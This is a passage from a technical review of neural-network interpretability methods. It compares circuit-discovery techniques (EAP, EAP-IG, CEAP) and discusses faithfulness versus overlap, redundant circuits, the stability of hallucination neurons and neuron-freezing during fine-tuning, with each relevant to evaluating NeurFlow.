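For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-made circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The whole model scores the right name above the wrong one by 3.80 on normal prompts and by 0.03 on corrupted ones, so a circuit with 0% faithfulness has lost essentially all of that preference. A circuit chosen the same way for the greater-than task was 51% faithful.

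A single missing connection can cause such a failure. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had about 1,000 connections. At around 250 connections, EAP's circuit overlapped more than a rival method's did with a circuit based on direct interventions, but the rival's circuit was much more faithful. Hanna and colleagues attribute EAP's failure mainly to one connection it missed, from the model's input to its first feed-forward layer.

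The researchers compared EAP with their own method, EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients. Across all connections, EAP's ranking agreed better than EAP-IG's with the ranking from direct interventions. EAP-IG's ranking agreed better only among roughly the top 50 connections, which were the ones that mattered most.

When the researchers ran each task's circuit on the other tasks, its faithfulness still correlated at 0.86 with the share of components the two circuits had in common, but the relationship was poor at moderate overlaps. For example, the circuit for naming a word's category and the circuit for matching capitals to countries had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit was 61% faithful on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit was only 20% faithful on the category task. Overlap can't predict this difference because it is the same in both directions.

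These results, like the earlier figures for circuits, don't transfer directly to NeurFlow, because a set of neurons has no connections to get wrong. But the 90% overlap was with a circuit that researchers had studied in detail, while NeurFlow's 14 of 16 is an overlap with its own output at another k, which is weaker evidence that the neurons are right.

### Greater stability without greater faithfulness

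A method can also become more stable while its faithfulness stays about the same. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, modified EAP-IG to reduce the effect of resampling. EAP-IG moves the model's input from the corrupted prompt to the normal one in K equal steps and multiplies a connection's average gradient by the total change in its activation. The new method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in activation during that step:

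$$\text{EAP-IG:}\;\; \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{j=0}^{K-1} g_j \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP:}\;\; \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} g_j\,(a^{j+1} - a^j)$$

Here a^j is the activation at step j and g_j is the gradient. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 0.8 and then to 1, with gradients of 3 and 1. EAP-IG gives 2 × 1 = 2, while CEAP gives 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.6. CEAP gives the first gradient more weight because most of the change happened in the first step. CEAP applies conductance, the extension of integrated gradients mentioned earlier, to connections.

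Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each of three tasks, extracted a circuit from each sample and calculated the Jaccard index for all six pairs of circuits. They did this on four language models. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and the two methods' circuits were about equally faithful.

They report the faithfulness figures to show that CEAP didn't become more stable by choosing irrelevant connections. Overlap alone could not have ruled that out. The result also suggests that many of the connections that changed between EAP-IG's samples had little effect on faithfulness, since choosing connections more consistently didn't improve it much.

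The modification wouldn't help NeurFlow. NeurFlow increases the neurons' own activations in equal steps, so every change in the CEAP formula is the same size and the two formulas give the same score.

### Different circuits that do the same work

High overlap doesn't prove faithfulness, nor does low overlap prove that the network works differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models handle rare and common words differently. In its copying task, the model is given a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, and should predict D. The researchers built prompts from words in four frequency ranges, plus a mixed control, and extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

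Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term *phantom specialization* for circuits that seem specialised when judged by overlap, although other tests don't support this. The circuits for different word frequencies had different connections, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found only for one frequency range also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between frequency ranges also gave no reliable evidence of different computations.

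A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have found a real difference. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer. In six models, removing components directly had already confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the network. The same circuit-finding procedure detected both the structural and the functional difference. In the main experiment, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so smaller effects remain possible. The study also didn't test for specialisation within components.

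Their explanation involves redundancy. The extraction method removes connections one at a time, keeping only those whose removal changes the output enough. If two connections serve the same function, the method can remove either one but then has to keep the other, and a small difference in the data can determine which one it keeps. NeurFlow is less exposed to this because it scores each neuron without removing the others. Two near-duplicates with equal weights would both score high, and one could be selected without the other only if their scores were close to the cut-off.

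A circuit's measured accuracy also depended on how it was tested. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, including connections the method rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections, and hid the differences between circuits. A removal test on neurons should likewise keep exactly the selected neurons.

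Low overlap can still reflect a real difference. Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts and found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits had almost nothing in common. They conclude that different templates activate different circuits. The findings on copying suggest testing each group's circuits on the other group's prompts. If the circuits also work on those prompts, the two groups of circuits may be different parts of a redundant mechanism.

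If only eight of 16 neurons remain selected when k changes, a researcher can run the equivalent test by checking whether the two sets are equally faithful on the same patches. If they are, the target may still depend on some feature, but the claim that it depends on these 16 particular neurons doesn't hold.

### Five diagnostics for hallucination neurons

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that a very small number of neurons in language models are linked to hallucination, meaning false answers. They tested both the stability and the effect of these neurons in two models, Gemma 3 4B and a medical version, MedGemma 4B, each of which has 348,160 feed-forward neurons.

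They asked each model every question ten times and kept only the questions it always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly. They then trained a probe to separate the two groups using the neurons' contributions. The probe used an *L1 penalty*, which sets most weights to exactly zero, and they selected the neurons with non-zero weights. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, an L1 penalty tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily.

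The protocol has five diagnostics. The table gives the threshold for a warning and the results for Gemma 3 4B on three sets of questions: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedical) and NQ-Open (web searches).

| Diagnostic | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with unselected neurons | More than about 30% of selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected one | 19 of 22 neurons |
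| Bootstrap stability | Average Jaccard index below 0.7 | 0.47, 0.69 and 0.45 |
| Agreement with an L2 penalty, which spreads weight over similar neurons | Less than 50% of the set shared | 10%, 25% and 0% |
| Suppression compared with random neurons from the same layers | No effect beyond the random neurons | TriviaQA accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, or to 48.2% with random neurons |
| Overlap between datasets and models | Average Jaccard index at or near zero | 0.29, 0.08 and 0 between datasets |

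The probes did detect hallucinations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons are predictive and have some causal effect, but are not the only location for hallucination.

The evidence for the causal effect is weaker than the evidence for the instability. Suppressing the selected neurons lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, but suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4, a difference of one point. The reported significance test compares suppression with no suppression, so it doesn't show that the selected neurons had a larger effect than random ones. On BioASQ, MedGemma's accuracy fell from 48.6% to 47.7% when the selected neurons were suppressed and rose to 50.4% when random ones were. The researchers didn't check whether suppression harms the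 model's other abilities, and they name this as the most important follow-up.

The overlap figures need careful interpretation because the sets are tiny. NQ-Open gave only four neurons, so replacing one lowers the Jaccard index to 3/5 = 0.6, which is enough to trigger the bootstrap warning. Conversely, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared only one neuron, but this overlap was significant under the hypergeometric test because the pool of neurons is so large. Cavus and colleagues describe their thresholds as empirical guidelines, not principled limits.

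The selections for BioASQ and NQ-Open shared no neurons, yet the probe trained on NQ-Open scored 0.81 on BioASQ. Separate sets of neurons can therefore carry much of the same information, as the copying circuits did. Neuron 4,146 in layer 16 appeared in three selections across two datasets and both models. The study didn't test the effect of removing that neuron alone, which would be a natural next experiment.

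NeurFlow's published evidence has counterparts to two of the five diagnostics. The removal experiments correspond to the suppression test, and the comparison with other attribution methods resembles the comparison of penalties. The paper also includes a test of k, which isn't one of the five. It doesn't include a bootstrap over photographs, the correlation between selected and unselected neurons, or the overlap between separate collections of images.

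### Checking the sample size by performance

Some researchers test the sample size without comparing neurons. *AWARe* (Liao, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to teach an image-and-text model a new task without destroying its old abilities. The method measures how strongly neurons respond to a small set of calibration examples, freezes the weights of the most active 30% of neurons in the layers being trained, and trains the rest.

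Doubling the calibration set from 200 to 400 examples did not improve the combined score, which reflects both how well the model kept its old abilities and how well it learned the new task. Three runs of the whole procedure with random samples of 200 examples scored 103.2, 103.0 and 102.8, and three with random samples of 400 scored 102.5, 102.7 and 102.5. Scores can exceed 100 because the new-task part is relative to ordinary training, which the method outperformed.

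This is the right test for someone who only wants to preserve a model's abilities, because it measures the intended result. But Liao and colleagues also conclude that the selected neurons themselves are consistent and statistically stable. They don't report how much the selected sets overlap, and different neurons could have protected the model equally well.

Their comparison of selection rules shows how little the performance measure can depend on which neurons are selected. The table gives the average accuracy on the old tasks after training on each of two new tasks.

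| Neurons frozen | After learning questions about diagrams | After learning image captions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.9 | 49.5 |
| Largest weights | 58.5 | 53.5 |
| Largest activations | 60.1 | 57.6 |

The researchers tested the effect of sample size on the diagram questions. On that task, freezing the neurons with the largest weights, which requires no calibration examples, gave about 84% of the improvement over random selection that choosing neurons by activation gave. On image captions, choosing by weight gave only half of the improvement, so the choice of neurons mattered more and a test of sample size would have been more demanding.

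Liao and colleagues could have used the same six runs to check whether the selected neurons were stable. The six sets of neurons form 15 pairs, of which six compare samples of equal size and nine compare a 200-example sample with a 400-example sample. Lower overlap in those nine pairs than in the other six would suggest that sample size has an effect beyond ordinary sampling noise. The overlaps would need a correction for chance, because sets that each contain 30% of the neurons would share some even if they were chosen at random.
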